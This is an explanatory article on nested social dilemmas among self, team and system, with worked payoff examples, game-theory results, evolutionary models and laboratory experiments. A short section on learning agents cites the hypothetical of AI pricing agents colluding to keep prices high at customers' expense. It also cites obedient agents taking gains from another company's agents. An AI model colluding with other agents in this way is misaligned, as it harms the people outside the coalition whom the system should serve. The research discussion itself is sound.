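# Self, Team and System: Three-Level Social Dilemmas in People and in Learning Agents

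## How one choice can serve yourself, your team or everyone

In a nested social dilemma, a person belongs to a team within a larger system, and a different act is best for each of the three. *Cooperation in Local and Global Groups* (Fellner and Lünser, 2008) gives a mild example from universities, where academics have to divide their working time between their own institute and the department around it, and time spent on either leaves less for their own books. An environmental activist has a similar choice between working for the neighbourhood and working for a national or international campaign. "Team" here means any subset of the system whose members share some interest, such as an office, a village, a country or a set of computer programs that work for one company.

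### The individual and the group

The three-level problem extends a simpler one with two levels. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, defined a social dilemma by two properties. Each individual gets a higher payoff from defecting (refusing to cooperate) than from cooperating, whatever the others do. Yet everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. One of his examples comes from Eugene, Oregon, where residents were asked to cycle or walk during pollution alerts. A single car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident is better off driving, and those who cycle breathe the drivers' exhaust. But if everyone drives, they are all worse off than if no one had.

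Both properties concern external payoffs such as money, comfort or clean air. People also care about conscience, social norms and the welfare of others, and Dawes kept these motives separate from the payoffs. Someone can therefore cooperate in a social dilemma without making a mistake, because she values something the payoffs leave out.

Social dilemmas are one kind of mixed-motive situation, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In *A Reorientation of Game Theory*, part of a book first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) chose the term because English had "partners" for people with a common interest and "opponents" for people in pure conflict, but no good word for the two sides in a strike or a negotiation. "Mixed" describes the relation between the two sides, each of which may know exactly what it wants.

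*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses football to show how a mixed-motive situation can turn into a social dilemma. Teammates who only want to win have no conflict. If they also get a bonus for each goal they score, they have mixed motives, since a player may now shoot when a pass would serve the team better. Goals still help the team, but the situation becomes a social dilemma when the opposing manager offers a much larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal.

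Game theorists use the Nash equilibrium to find the stable outcomes of such situations. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, test for one by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known two-player social dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both defected. Mutual cooperation fails the announcement test because a player who hears that the other will cooperate would rather defect.

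People do not always defect, however. The mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the game at the RAND Corporation in January 1950 to show that the equilibrium could be a poor forecast, and players in many later experiments have managed some cooperation. Holt and Roth still find the equilibrium useful here because it explains why cooperation is hard to keep up when somebody can always gain by defecting.

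For larger groups, experimenters commonly use the public goods game. Each of n players receives some tokens, chooses how many to put into a common pot and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number M and divides the result equally among all n players, including any who put in nothing. Each token in the pot therefore brings every player M/n, the per-person return. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), the game is a social dilemma when M lies between 1 and n. With four players and M = 1.6, a player who contributes one token gets back 0.4 and so loses 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6 and so gains 0.6.

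A player who keeps his tokens and still collects his share of the pot is free-riding, which means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Free Rider Problem*, he reasons that he will have the good anyway if the others produce it, and that his contribution won't bring it about if they don't, so he is better off keeping what he has.

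The same article argues that whether a situation is a free-rider problem can depend on which agents one looks at, which matters when teams are involved. Climate change is a free-rider problem among nations that persist through time, because all of them will end up worse off than if all had cut their emissions. It seems not to be one among individuals, because people who are old and rich today pass most of the harm on to the young and to future generations, and are not worse off for having failed to cut back.

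### Adding a team

Wit and Kerr (2002), in *Me versus just us versus us all*, used the name "nested social dilemma" for a conflict among private, subgroup and collective interests. The subgroup level makes parochial cooperation possible, which means making a personal sacrifice to help only one's own team. Universal cooperation means making a personal sacrifice to help everyone in the system. A purely selfish person does neither. The two kinds of cooperation can interfere with each other because they draw on the same time and money.

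*Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani, 2026) gives climate change and antibiotic resistance as examples of problems that people can act on at several scales. A household can insulate its home, join a local adaptation project or support national and global policy. In an ordinary public goods game, enough contributors solve the problem. In a multilevel game, they must also choose the same scale, because if they split between the local and global projects, both may fall short.

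### The three-account game

Experimenters put this choice into numbers by giving each player three accounts. The system has N people in teams of n. A token in the private account is worth 1 to its owner. A token in the team account pays *a* to each of the n teammates, giver included, and a token in the common account pays *b* to each of the N people in the system. A player's payoff is then:

payoff = tokens kept + *a* × (all tokens in the team's account) + *b* × (all tokens in the common account)

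The game is linear, meaning that every token has the same effect however many others are already there. Self, team and system all pull in different directions under these conditions:

- ***a* and *b* are both below 1.** The giver gets back less than the token she gave up, whichever shared account she chooses, so keeping it pays her best.
- ***a* × n is above 1.** The teammates together receive more than the token was worth in her pocket. The team therefore gains when its members give to the team account instead of keeping.
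- ***a* is above *b*.** Every teammate gets more from a token in the team account than from one in the common account, so the team prefers its own account.
- ***b* × N is above *a* × n.** Counting everyone, the common account produces the largest total.

A full three-way conflict requires the ratio *a*/*b* to lie between 1 and N/n, which is the number of teams when they are of equal size. If the ratio were below 1, the common account would be better for the team too, and a loyal team member would have no reason to favour the team account. If it were above N/n, *a* × n would exceed *b* × N, and parochial cooperation would be best for the whole system. With two teams, the common account must return to each person more than half of what the team account returns. With ten teams, more than a tenth is enough, so the conflict can arise even where the common good brings each person very little.

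Fellner and Lünser met every condition by setting *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.3 in a system of eight players split into two teams of four. A token then produces a total of 1.6 in the team account and 2.4 in the common account. In a comparison version, they lowered *b* to 0.2, which made the two totals equal, so neither shared account was better for the system as a whole. In both versions, keeping everything is the only equilibrium for players who care only about their own payoff, even when the game is repeated for a known number of rounds.

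The result depends on the linear rule. Pilgrim and colleagues instead paid a bonus only when at least two of the three people in a team, or four of the six in the system, contributed. A contribution that brings the total up to the threshold can then return at least as much as the contributor gave up, so keeping is no longer always the best choice.

### A worked example

In this example, there are two teams of three players, each player has ten tokens, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4. The table shows what happens to one player's ten tokens in each account.

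| Account | The player gets | Each teammate gets | Each outsider gets | Team total | System total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Private | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Team | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Common | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

The private account is best for the player, the team account for the team and the common account for the system.

If all six people keep their tokens, each ends with 10. If all give to their team accounts, each gets 15, and if all give to the common account, each gets 24. But if one person keeps her ten tokens while the other five give theirs to the common account, she ends with 30 (her own 10 plus 0.4 × 50), and the five contributors drop to 20 each.

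A whole team can do something similar. If its three members move their 30 tokens from the common account to their own, each receives 15 from the team account and still collects 12 from the other team's contributions. That makes 27 each and leaves the members of the other team with 12. Treat each team as a single player that can use either shared account, and the payoff to each of its members looks like this:

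| | Other team gives to the common account | Other team gives to its own account |
|---|---:|---:|
| **This team gives to the common account** | 24 | 12 |
| **This team gives to its own account** | 27 | 15 |

A team gains 3 per member by using its own account, whatever the other team does. But if both teams do so, everyone gets 15 instead of 24, so the two teams face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

There is another dilemma inside each team. Without the common account, three teammates choose between keeping and giving to the team. If all give, each gets 15. If one keeps while the other two give, the keeper gets 20 and the givers get 10 each. If all keep, each gets 10, and if only one gives, that member gets 5. Keeping always earns a member 5 more than giving, but all three are better off if everyone gives than if everyone keeps. Contributions from the other team to the common account add the same amount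 to each member's payoff, so they do not change this choice.

In this game, whether loyalty to the team helps the system depends on where the loyal member would otherwise have put the tokens. Moving ten tokens from a private account to a team account adds 5 to the system's total, while moving ten from the common account to a team account subtracts 9. Team loyalty therefore lowers the system's total if more than about 36 per cent (5 in 14) of the tokens it attracts would otherwise have gone to the common account. Unlike in games where teams can harm each other, a token in the team account neither helps nor directly harms outsiders.

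### When the players are learning programs

Computer scientists study the same structure with reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy often starts out random, and a learning algorithm then adjusts it to raise the total reward over time (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*). Learning is easier when the same action in the same state keeps bringing the same expected reward. But when several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment and keeps changing its behaviour. An agent's expected reward can then change even though its own policy and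 the rules of the environment stay the same, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, and the usual guarantees that a single learner will converge no longer hold.

The worked example shows how this can mislead an agent. Suppose all six agents give ten tokens each to the common account, and each earns 24. Five of them then learn to keep their tokens. If the sixth now tries keeping for the first time, it earns 10. From those two experiences, giving looks far better, although keeping earns 6 more than giving in both situations.

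A designer who controls all the agents could remove the conflict of interest by rewarding each one with the average payoff of the whole system. In the example, an agent would then earn 0.4 from a token it puts in the common account, 0.25 from one it puts in the team account and about 0.17 from one it keeps. But Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, note that purely pro-social agents may not be possible when the agents come from different manufacturers, or when people and AI systems act together. They propose a model called credo, which lets an agent divide weight among its own reward, its team's and the system's.

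The same difficulty arises when agents have different owners, even if every agent does exactly what its owner wants. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that aligning each agent with its own principal cannot prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. If the two teams in the example belonged to two companies, an obedient team would take the 27 and leave the other company's agents with 12. More cooperation among agents is not always good either. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a separate kind of failure and use markets as their example. Pricing agents that agreed to keep prices high would be cooperating well as a team, but their customers would pay more.

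## What game theory says about teams inside a larger system

In the three-account game, tokens in a team account don't affect outsiders, but in a war or a strike, one side's gain is often the other's loss. Palfrey and Rosenthal modelled such conflicts in 1983 as team games, in which two teams compete and each player decides whether to pay to contribute to their team's effort. A contribution raises the payoffs of everyone on the contributor's team and lowers those of the other team.

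Bornstein and Hurwitz (1993), in *Team Games as Models of Intergroup Conflicts*, argue that simpler games each leave out one of the problem's two levels. A two-person game treats each team as a single player, so it cannot show how hard it is to get members to contribute. An ordinary public goods game shows this but has no opponent. The two levels also affect each other, since a team needs contributions because of the conflict, and the contributions decide who wins.

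*Intergroup Conflict* (Bornstein, 2002) classifies team games into several types. In each type, the payoffs determine whether the best choices for the individual, the group and the collective (both groups together) agree or conflict. Whether a loyal team member helps the system therefore depends on which game the teams are playing.

### The intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma

The team game that experimenters have used most puts one Prisoner's Dilemma inside each team and another between the teams. In 2000, Goren and Bornstein, in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, defined it by three properties:

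- A player earns more by withholding a contribution than by making it, whatever everyone else does.
- A player earns more if all her team contributes than if none of it does, whatever the other team does.
- Everyone earns less if all the players in both teams contribute than if nobody does.

Suppose that there are two teams of three and that each player starts with 20 tokens. A contribution costs the contributor 10 tokens. It gives 5 to each member of her team, herself included, and takes 5 from each member of the other team. A player's payoff is then:

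payoff = 20 − 10 (if she contributes) + 5 × (contributors in her team − contributors in the other team)

One contribution costs the contributor a net 5 tokens. Her team as a whole gains 5, because its members receive 15 and she pays 10. The other team loses 15, so the system loses 10. If whole teams act together, each member of a team gets:

| | Other team withholds | Other team contributes |
|---|---:|---:|
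| **This team withholds** | 20 | 5 |
| **This team contributes** | 25 | 10 |

Each team gains 5 per member by contributing, whatever the other team does. But if both contribute, their efforts cancel out and everyone ends with 10, instead of the 20 they would have if neither team contributed.

Here, a player who free-rides to save her own tokens does what would be best for the system. Dawes gave the example of a large battle as a social dilemma, in which each soldier is safer taking no chances, but an army is routed if nobody in it takes chances. The battle would not happen, though, if the soldiers on both sides hung back.

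The size of the harm to outsiders decides whether team loyalty is good for the whole. Let a contribution take *h* tokens from each of the three outsiders instead of 5. The system's total then changes by 15 − 10 − 3*h*, or 5 − 3*h*. With no harm at all, a contribution adds 5, as it did in the team account of the earlier example. The total stays the same when *h* is 5/3, and above that every contribution makes the system poorer. (Some laboratory games let players help their own team without harming the other.)

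### Chicken and assurance between teams

Small changes in the payoffs can change a loyal team's best choice. The next table again treats each team as a single player and shows each member's payoff. It uses the same four numbers for three games, and "fight" means contributing to the conflict.

| Game between the teams | Neither fights | Only this team fights | Only the other team fights | Both fight |
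|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 20 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Chicken | 20 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Assurance | 25 | 20 | 5 | 10 |

In Chicken, a fight between the two teams is the worst outcome for both. Each team does best to fight if the other will yield and to yield if the other will fight. A loyal team therefore has a reason to look stubborn, but if neither team yields, they end up in that fight.

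In the assurance game, each team does best by doing what the other does. It gains nothing by attacking a peaceful opponent, so what is best for the team is also best for the system as long as each team trusts the other to hold back. A team that expects an attack will still fight, because fighting back gives it 10 and holding back gives it 5.

Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir (1996), in *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, had people play Chicken within their team and between teams at the same time. They compared this intergroup game, played by two teams of two, with a two-person game and a game played by a single group of four. Participants played repeatedly and could signal before each round whether they meant to cooperate. They cooperated considerably less in the intergroup game than in either of the others. Four people had to coordinate in both the intergroup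 and single-group games, so Bornstein and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the strategic structure of the game.

### Teams on a shared road network

Teams can also harm the system when no one is trying to defeat anyone else. In a congestion game, each player chooses a route, and a road becomes slower as more traffic uses it. Independent drivers settle into a Wardrop equilibrium, where no driver can get a faster trip by switching routes. A team could be a freight company that chooses routes for all its trucks to minimise their total travel time.

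When players such as drivers form teams, the total cost can rise even though they coordinate more. According to Huang, in *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games*, Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler showed this in 2006 for several types of games. They measured the damage by the "price of collusion", the worst-case ratio of the total cost at equilibrium after coalitions form to the total cost before.

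Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, give a small example of such harm. Company 1 has 2 units of freight and Company 2 has 3. There are three roads:

- **Road 1** is open only to Company 1. Each unit of freight on it pays a cost equal to the traffic.
- **Road 2** is open to both companies and also costs as much as the traffic on it.
- **Road 3** is open only to Company 2 and costs twice its traffic.

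If every driver chooses independently, Company 1's drivers all take Road 1. Two units of Company 2's freight take Road 2 and one takes Road 3. Every unit then pays 2, for a total of 10, which is the lowest possible.

If Company 1 chooses for its drivers, it can move half a unit from Road 1 to Road 2. Road 1 then costs 1.5 and Road 2 costs 2.5, so Company 1 pays 1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.5 instead of 4. Company 2 still has two units on Road 2, so its bill rises from 6 to 7, and the total is now 10.5. When Company 2 also coordinates its drivers, it moves a little freight to Road 3, and the companies settle at a total of about 10.48, with Company 1 paying 3.46 and Company 2 paying 7.02.

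No selfish driver would leave Road 1 for Road 2, where the trip is worse. Company 1 sends some of its drivers there anyway to improve the trip for their colleagues. The sacrifice these drivers make is parochial cooperation, and it harms the system because the other company loses more than Company 1 gains.

A coalition can even harm itself. In another example from Cominetti and colleagues, one unit of independent traffic and one unit of company traffic share a road whose cost equals the traffic on it. Each group also has a private road, with a cost of 1.9 for the independent drivers and 2.8 for the company. Without coordination, all the company's drivers use the shared road and 0.9 units of independent traffic join them. Every driver's cost is then 1.9, for a total of 3.80.

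If the company coordinates, it sends 0.1 units by its private road to relieve the shared one. But another 0.1 units of independent traffic then move onto the shared road, so its cost stays at 1.9. The company's cost is now 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1.99, the independent drivers' cost is still 1.9, and the total is 3.89. The company cannot gain by changing back, because moving all its trucks to the shared road would raise its cost to 2.00 if the independent traffic stayed at its new level.

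The drivers in these examples have different sets of roads to choose from. Teams can help everyone when all drivers travel between the same two places and can use any of several parallel roads. For this case, Wan (2012) proved in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* that coalitions reduce travel time for both their members and the drivers who remain independent, provided that the travel time on each road rises with traffic at a constant or increasing rate.

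Take one unit of traffic and two roads, one costing 10 plus its traffic and the other costing 1 plus ten times its traffic. The equilibrium costs work out as follows:

| Who chooses the routes | Total cost |
|---|---:|
| Every driver separately | 10.09 |
| One team for half the traffic, the rest separately | 8.82 |
| Two teams, each for half the traffic | 8.45 |
| One team for all the traffic | 8.25 |

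Independent drivers crowd onto the second road until it costs as much as the first. A team keeps some of its members off the second road, which lowers the cost for everyone still on it. When one team makes up half the traffic, the average cost per unit is 9.36 for team members and 8.27 for outsiders. Both groups do better than they would without a team, but outsiders do best because they benefit from the lighter traffic without taking the higher-cost road. Wan proved that, on parallel roads in general, the cost to independent drivers is never higher than the average cost to a team's members.

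This gives teams a reason to split up. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (Wan, 2015) uses the same two roads and starts with two teams of equal size. Each team's cost at equilibrium is 4.23 (the paper prints 4.14, but its traffic figures give 4.23). If one owner divides her team into two halves that choose separately, their combined cost falls to 4.125. The other team's cost rises to 4.59, and the total rises from 8.45 to 8.71. The smaller teams have less reason to keep traffic off the lower-cost road, and the undivided team responds by using the higher-cost road more.

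The effects of mergers between existing teams are harder to predict than those of independent drivers forming teams. Huang proved that when all drivers share a start and destination, mergers never increase total travel time if two conditions hold. Travel time on every road must rise linearly with traffic, and the network must be "well-designed", meaning that the best overall plan never takes traffic off a road when total traffic grows. If either condition fails, a merger can increase total travel time, even on three parallel roads.

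In all these cases, the teams minimise their own costs. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024) instead studies groups of *k* agents that work together to minimise the cost of the whole system. It analyses outcomes that no such group can improve by changing its members' choices together. As *k* grows, fewer bad outcomes meet this condition. Concern for others without joint action does not guarantee a similar improvement. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011), the upper bound on how far an equilibrium can fall short of the best outcome rises as players in congestion games become more altruistic. This may happen because altruists refuse moves that would help them but hurt others more, and so stay in some poor arrangements that selfish players would leave. The bound concerns the worst case, and typical outcomes may be much better.

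### Team reasoning

In the games so far, someone has already decided what a team will do. Philosophers and economists including Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold have asked how separate people could reason their way to acting as a team. A player who uses team reasoning asks what *we* want and what she should do to help achieve it, whereas an ordinary player asks what she herself wants and how to achieve that.

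Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, explain the difference with a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose left or right. They get 2 each if both choose left, 1 each if both choose right, and nothing if they choose differently. Two footballers are in this position if one passes left or right while the other runs left or right, and they are more likely to score on the left.

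Left seems the obvious choice, but ordinary game theory cannot justify it, because both players choosing right is also a Nash equilibrium. Each player has a reason to choose left only if she expects the other to choose it, so the reasoning is circular. Team reasoning avoids this problem. Each player finds the combination of choices that is best for the group and, if there is only one, does her part in it.

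Caring about the other player does not solve the problem in Hi-Lo. Suppose each player gives a weight of 0.6 to her own payoff and 0.4 to the other's. In Hi-Lo, the two payoffs are always equal, so their weighted average equals the original payoff and the game does not change. The same weights do change a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. It is worth 3.0, compared with 2.8 for defecting, if the other player cooperates, and 2.2, compared with 2.0, if the other player defects.

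Colman and colleagues ran two experiments for real money with games that had a single Nash equilibrium and another outcome that was better for both players. In the first, 81 people responded to lifelike stories with five options per player. The second used abstract games with three options. Most players preferred the team-reasoning choices to the equilibrium choices. These results count against the prediction that people will choose the equilibrium, but they don't show how people made their choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, someone may also cooperate because they give weight to the other player's payoff.

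With only two players, "we" clearly means both of them. In a nested social dilemma, "we" could mean at least two groups, and the best action for us depends on which one is meant. In the worked example with three accounts, a player should use the team account if "we" means her three-person team, and the common account if it means all six people. In the intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma, she should contribute if "we" means her team and withhold if it means everyone. The procedure finds the best plan for a given group, so it can't be used to choose between the two groups.

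The players can also disagree about who "we" are. In the three-account example, if one team reasons for itself and the other reasons for everybody, the first gains and the second loses, even though everyone has reasoned as part of a group.

### Selection between groups

Evolutionary biologists have a different explanation of how cooperation can survive, one that doesn't require anyone to reason. In multilevel selection, individuals compete within groups while the groups also grow at different rates. Defectors outcompete cooperators within each group because they avoid the sacrifices that cooperators make. But groups with many cooperators can grow faster than others, so cooperators may still become more common in the population as a whole.

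Imagine two groups of 100, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Each individual leaves, on average, one offspring plus twice the share of cooperators in its group, and cooperators leave 0.2 fewer than that. After one generation, in which the offspring replace their parents, the numbers are:

| | Cooperators before | Cooperators after |
|---|---:|---:|
| First group | 80 of 100 (80%) | 192 of 244 (78.7%) |
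| Second group | 20 of 100 (20%) | 24 of 136 (17.6%) |
| Both groups | 100 of 200 (50%) | 216 of 380 (56.8%) |

The share of cooperators falls in each group but rises overall, because the first group grows much faster. This cannot last if the groups stay separate, because defectors will slowly take over both, and the first group will lose its advantage as it loses its cooperators. The overall rise can continue only if some process keeps producing groups with many cooperators.

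In the model that Traulsen and Nowak published in 2006, the process is splitting. Offspring stay in their parent's group, and a group that reaches its maximum size can split in two, in which case another group dies out. Groups of cooperators grow faster and so split more often. Traulsen and Nowak found that selection favours cooperation if

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

where *b* is the benefit of a cooperative act to its recipient, *c* is its cost to the cooperator, *n* is the maximum group size and *m* is the number of groups. The formula assumes that groups rarely split and that payoffs have only a small effect on how fast individuals reproduce. With 20 groups of at most 10 members, the benefit must be more than 1.5 times the cost. With only five such groups, it must be more than three times the cost, so an act that costs 1 and brings 2 would meet the condition in the first population and fail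 it in the second.

The cooperation that spreads in this model is limited to members of the same group. When a group splits, another one disappears. The result explains how teams of cooperators can replace other teams, but it does not imply that teams will cooperate with each other.

Some biologists object that kin selection explains the same result without treating groups as a separate level of selection. Kin selection favours a costly act if the benefit goes to individuals who are likely enough to carry the same trait. The kin-selection and group-selection calculations give the same answer for the two groups above. The trait's variance (a measure of how much individuals differ) is 0.25 in the whole population, of which 0.09 is between the groups and 0.16 is within them.

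- **Multilevel selection** adds a gain between groups to a loss within them. A group's average number of offspring rises by 1.8 as its share of cooperators goes from none to all, and being a cooperator costs an individual 0.2. The sum is 1.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.13.
- **Kin selection** starts from relatedness, here the part of the variance that lies between groups, which is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. It multiplies the benefit by relatedness and subtracts the cost: 0.25 × (0.36 × 2 − 0.2) = 0.13.

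Dividing 0.13 by the average number of offspring, 1.9, gives the rise of 6.8 percentage points in the table. Both methods predict the same change, so the dispute in this example is about how to describe the cause.

A benefit to the group is not enough for selection to favour cooperation. de Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013), in *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, studied bacteria that cooperate by swarming, which lets the population expand but burdens each cell. Using competition experiments and a mathematical model, they found that relatedness must be high for selection to favour bacteria that always cooperate. Bacteria that switch the cooperative genes on and off do well under a wider range of conditions, because they benefit from expansion without bearing the full burden.

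Dividing a population into more groups does not always increase cooperation either. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* models individuals who can respond to how others treated them before. With the total population fixed at 120, having more, smaller groups increased cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was 1.5, reduced it at a benefit of 3 and made no difference at 6. In the two-level model of *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, cheaters reproduce faster than cooperators within a group, yet under some conditions cooperators cannot survive in the long run without them.

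### Which equilibrium players reach

A game can have several equilibria, and its payoffs alone often do not determine which one people or learning programs will reach. When two teams play the intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, it can be an equilibrium for both to contribute in every round, or for each to withhold as long as the other does. Everyone is better off if both teams withhold, but contributing in every round protects a team from being exploited.

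Goren and Bornstein had 120 students play the game for 60 rounds in sessions of two three-person teams. In ten sessions, nobody could talk. In the other ten, teammates could talk to each other but not to the other team. Players contributed 25 per cent of the time without discussion and 63 per cent with it. Outcomes varied widely among the sessions with discussion. Four eventually reached peace, with no contributions from either team, three moved towards full conflict, and three stayed in between.

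Without discussion, contributions fell gradually. Goren and Bornstein think it more likely that individuals were learning they earned more by not contributing than that the teams were making peace. Simulations of players who repeat whatever has earned them more had closely reproduced the same decline in earlier experiments. The teams that made peace after talking seem to have done so by responding to each other's choices. All twenty sessions used the same payoffs, so the payoffs cannot explain why some pairs of teams that could talk stopped fighting and others fought harder.

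## Laboratory experiments with a private, a team and a common account

In the intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma, people can help their own team only by hurting the other. The three-account game removes this harm, so experiments with it show how much team loyalty reduces contributions to the common account when the teams are not in conflict.

### Which group people have in mind

Wit and Kerr showed that the way an experimenter presents a group can shape whom its members think of as "we". They had people in groups of six weigh their private interest against the interests of their subgroup and of the whole collective. In the first of three experiments, they drew attention to the participants as six individuals, as two subgroups or as one collective. Participants then cared more about the level the experimenters had emphasized and gave more to it.

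When a level stands out, people may also expect others to give to it, which makes it a safer place for their own tokens. But participants' concern for that level rose along with their contributions, so expectations probably don't fully explain why they gave more.

Contributions to the collective were lowest when participants saw themselves as two subgroups. Wit and Kerr's other two experiments tested ways to raise contributions without abolishing the subgroups. In the second, they individuated the members of a subgroup by presenting them as distinct people. This raised concern for the collective and contributions to it, whether they individuated the participant's own subgroup, the opposing one or both. The third experiment used cross-categorisation, in which people from opposing subgroups also share another category, as when employees of two rival departments sing in the same choir. This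 also raised contributions to the collective.

People's sense of the group can also depend on where the resources start. Polzer, Stewart and Simmons (1999), in *A Social Categorization Explanation for Framing Effects in Nested Social Dilemmas*, varied whether each subgroup's resources started with the individuals, the subgroup or the collective. When everything starts with the collective, people decide how much to take out, as villagers do with a shared pasture, whereas when everything starts with individuals, they decide how much to put in, as in a public goods game.

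Participants left or put more in the collective account when both subgroups' resources started at the same level, even if that was the individual or subgroup level. A tendency to leave resources where they started cannot alone explain this, because the other subgroup's starting point also mattered. Polzer and colleagues attribute the result to social categorisation, because people who face the same situation more readily see themselves as one group.

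### When the common account pays more

Players in an ordinary public goods game usually give more when the per-person return is higher. With three accounts, the extra tokens for the common account can come from private accounts or from the team account, and the system gains more when they come from private accounts. If the team account returns 0.4 to each of four people and the common account returns 0.3 to each of eight, moving a token to the common account adds 1.4 to the system's total if it comes from a private account and 0.8 if it comes from the team account.

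*Only for my own neighborhood?* (Blackwell and McKee, 2003) was the first study to vary the returns. It used teams of four in a system of twelve and raised the return on the common account. Participants showed the more favourable pattern, giving more to the common account by taking tokens from their private accounts and leaving the team account as it was. However, Fellner and Lünser point out that these results rest on only one independent observation per condition. People who play together for many rounds react to each other, so their choices are not independent evidence.

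Fellner and Lünser's own experiment had eight independent groups of eight in each condition, made up of 128 students in Bonn. The students played for 20 rounds, with 20 points to divide in each. When the common return was 0.2, so that both shared accounts produced the same total, they gave an average of 10.9 points to the team and 1.4 to the common account. When it was 0.3, they gave 4.6 to the team and 5.7 to the common account. (The translated instructions in the 2008 working paper put the higher return at 0.4, but the students' earnings fit 0.3.)

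With the better return, students at first favoured the common account, but their contributions to it fell quickly. Their contributions to the team account held steady until the last round. In the second half of the game, they gave slightly more on average to the team account than to the common account, though the difference was not statistically significant. Fellner and Lünser conclude that people tried to cooperate as a system, failed, and then maintained what cooperation they could within their teams.

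Besides returning more to the giver, the team account let students see what each teammate had contributed, and the screen highlighted the largest contribution in colour. For the common account, they saw only the total and the average. In the 2014 version of the study, Fellner and Lünser found that giving to the common account lasted only when players could see what members of the larger group contributed. Some of the apparent loyalty to a team may therefore be a preference for the account where people can see what others give.

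The effect of one round on the next also favoured the team. After a round of high giving to the team account, students gave more to that account and less to the common one. After a round of high giving to the common account, they gave more to the common account but no less to the team.

People also shift their contributions towards the more cooperative group when neither group contains the other. McCarter, Samek and Sheremeta (2014), in *Divided Loyalists Or Conditional Cooperators?*, had 104 students play two public goods games at once, with a single budget to divide between them. Some students had the same three partners in both games, while others had a different set in each. Average contributions were 56.6 per cent higher with two different sets of partners, because students could move their support to whichever group cooperated more. This contradicted a theory that belonging to two groups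 would divide people's loyalties and make them give less. In a nested system, the same habit can move tokens from the common account, which benefits everyone, to a team account, which benefits only that team.

In two later studies, the participants were not mainly students and made their decisions without feedback from earlier rounds. Gallier, Goeschl and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling up?*, recruited 616 residents of four districts in Heidelberg and Mannheim, who each divided €8 online. The team consisted of four people from one district, and the system added four from another district in the same region. Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *Multilevel public goods game*, recruited 802 people in the UK and told them nothing about the other members of their groups. Four conditions had different returns from the common account, and a fifth had no common account.

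All three experiments used two teams of four. The next table shows the average share of their endowment that people put in each account, rounded to the nearest percent. The German residents in the table did not know that their teammates were neighbours. The British averages come from the study's working paper, *Multilevel Public Goods Game* by Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2020).

| Participants | Team return | Common return | Kept | Team | Common |
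|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Students in Bonn | 0.4 | 0.2 | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| | 0.4 | 0.3 | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Residents of two German cities | 0.5 | 0.25 | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| | 0.5 | 0.5 | 26% | 16% | 58% |
| People in the UK | 0.6 | no account | 39% | 61% | – |
| | 0.6 | 0.15 | 28% | 46% | 27% |
| | 0.6 | 0.3 | 25% | 44% | 32% |
| | 0.6 | 0.45 | 21% | 36% | 42% |
| | 0.6 | 0.6 | 24% | 32% | 44% |

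In every experiment, when the common return rose, participants moved tokens to the common account mainly from the team account. The German residents moved about a fifth of their money from the team to the common account and kept almost the same amount for themselves. In the UK, the total given to the two shared accounts did not rise significantly, either from one step to the next or as a trend. It was somewhat higher at a common return of 0.45 than at 0.15, so a small part of the increase in the common account may have come from private holdings.

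The Bonn students even kept more for themselves when the common account became more productive. Their total giving fell from 12.3 points out of 20 to 10.3, according to Fellner and Lünser's 2008 working paper, although Catola and colleagues list the study among those in which total giving rose. The students still earned more, about 30.8 points per round instead of 27.4, because each token in the common account produced more. But they reached only 64 per cent of the highest possible earnings, compared with 86 per cent when the two shared accounts were equally productive and it did not matter which one they chose.

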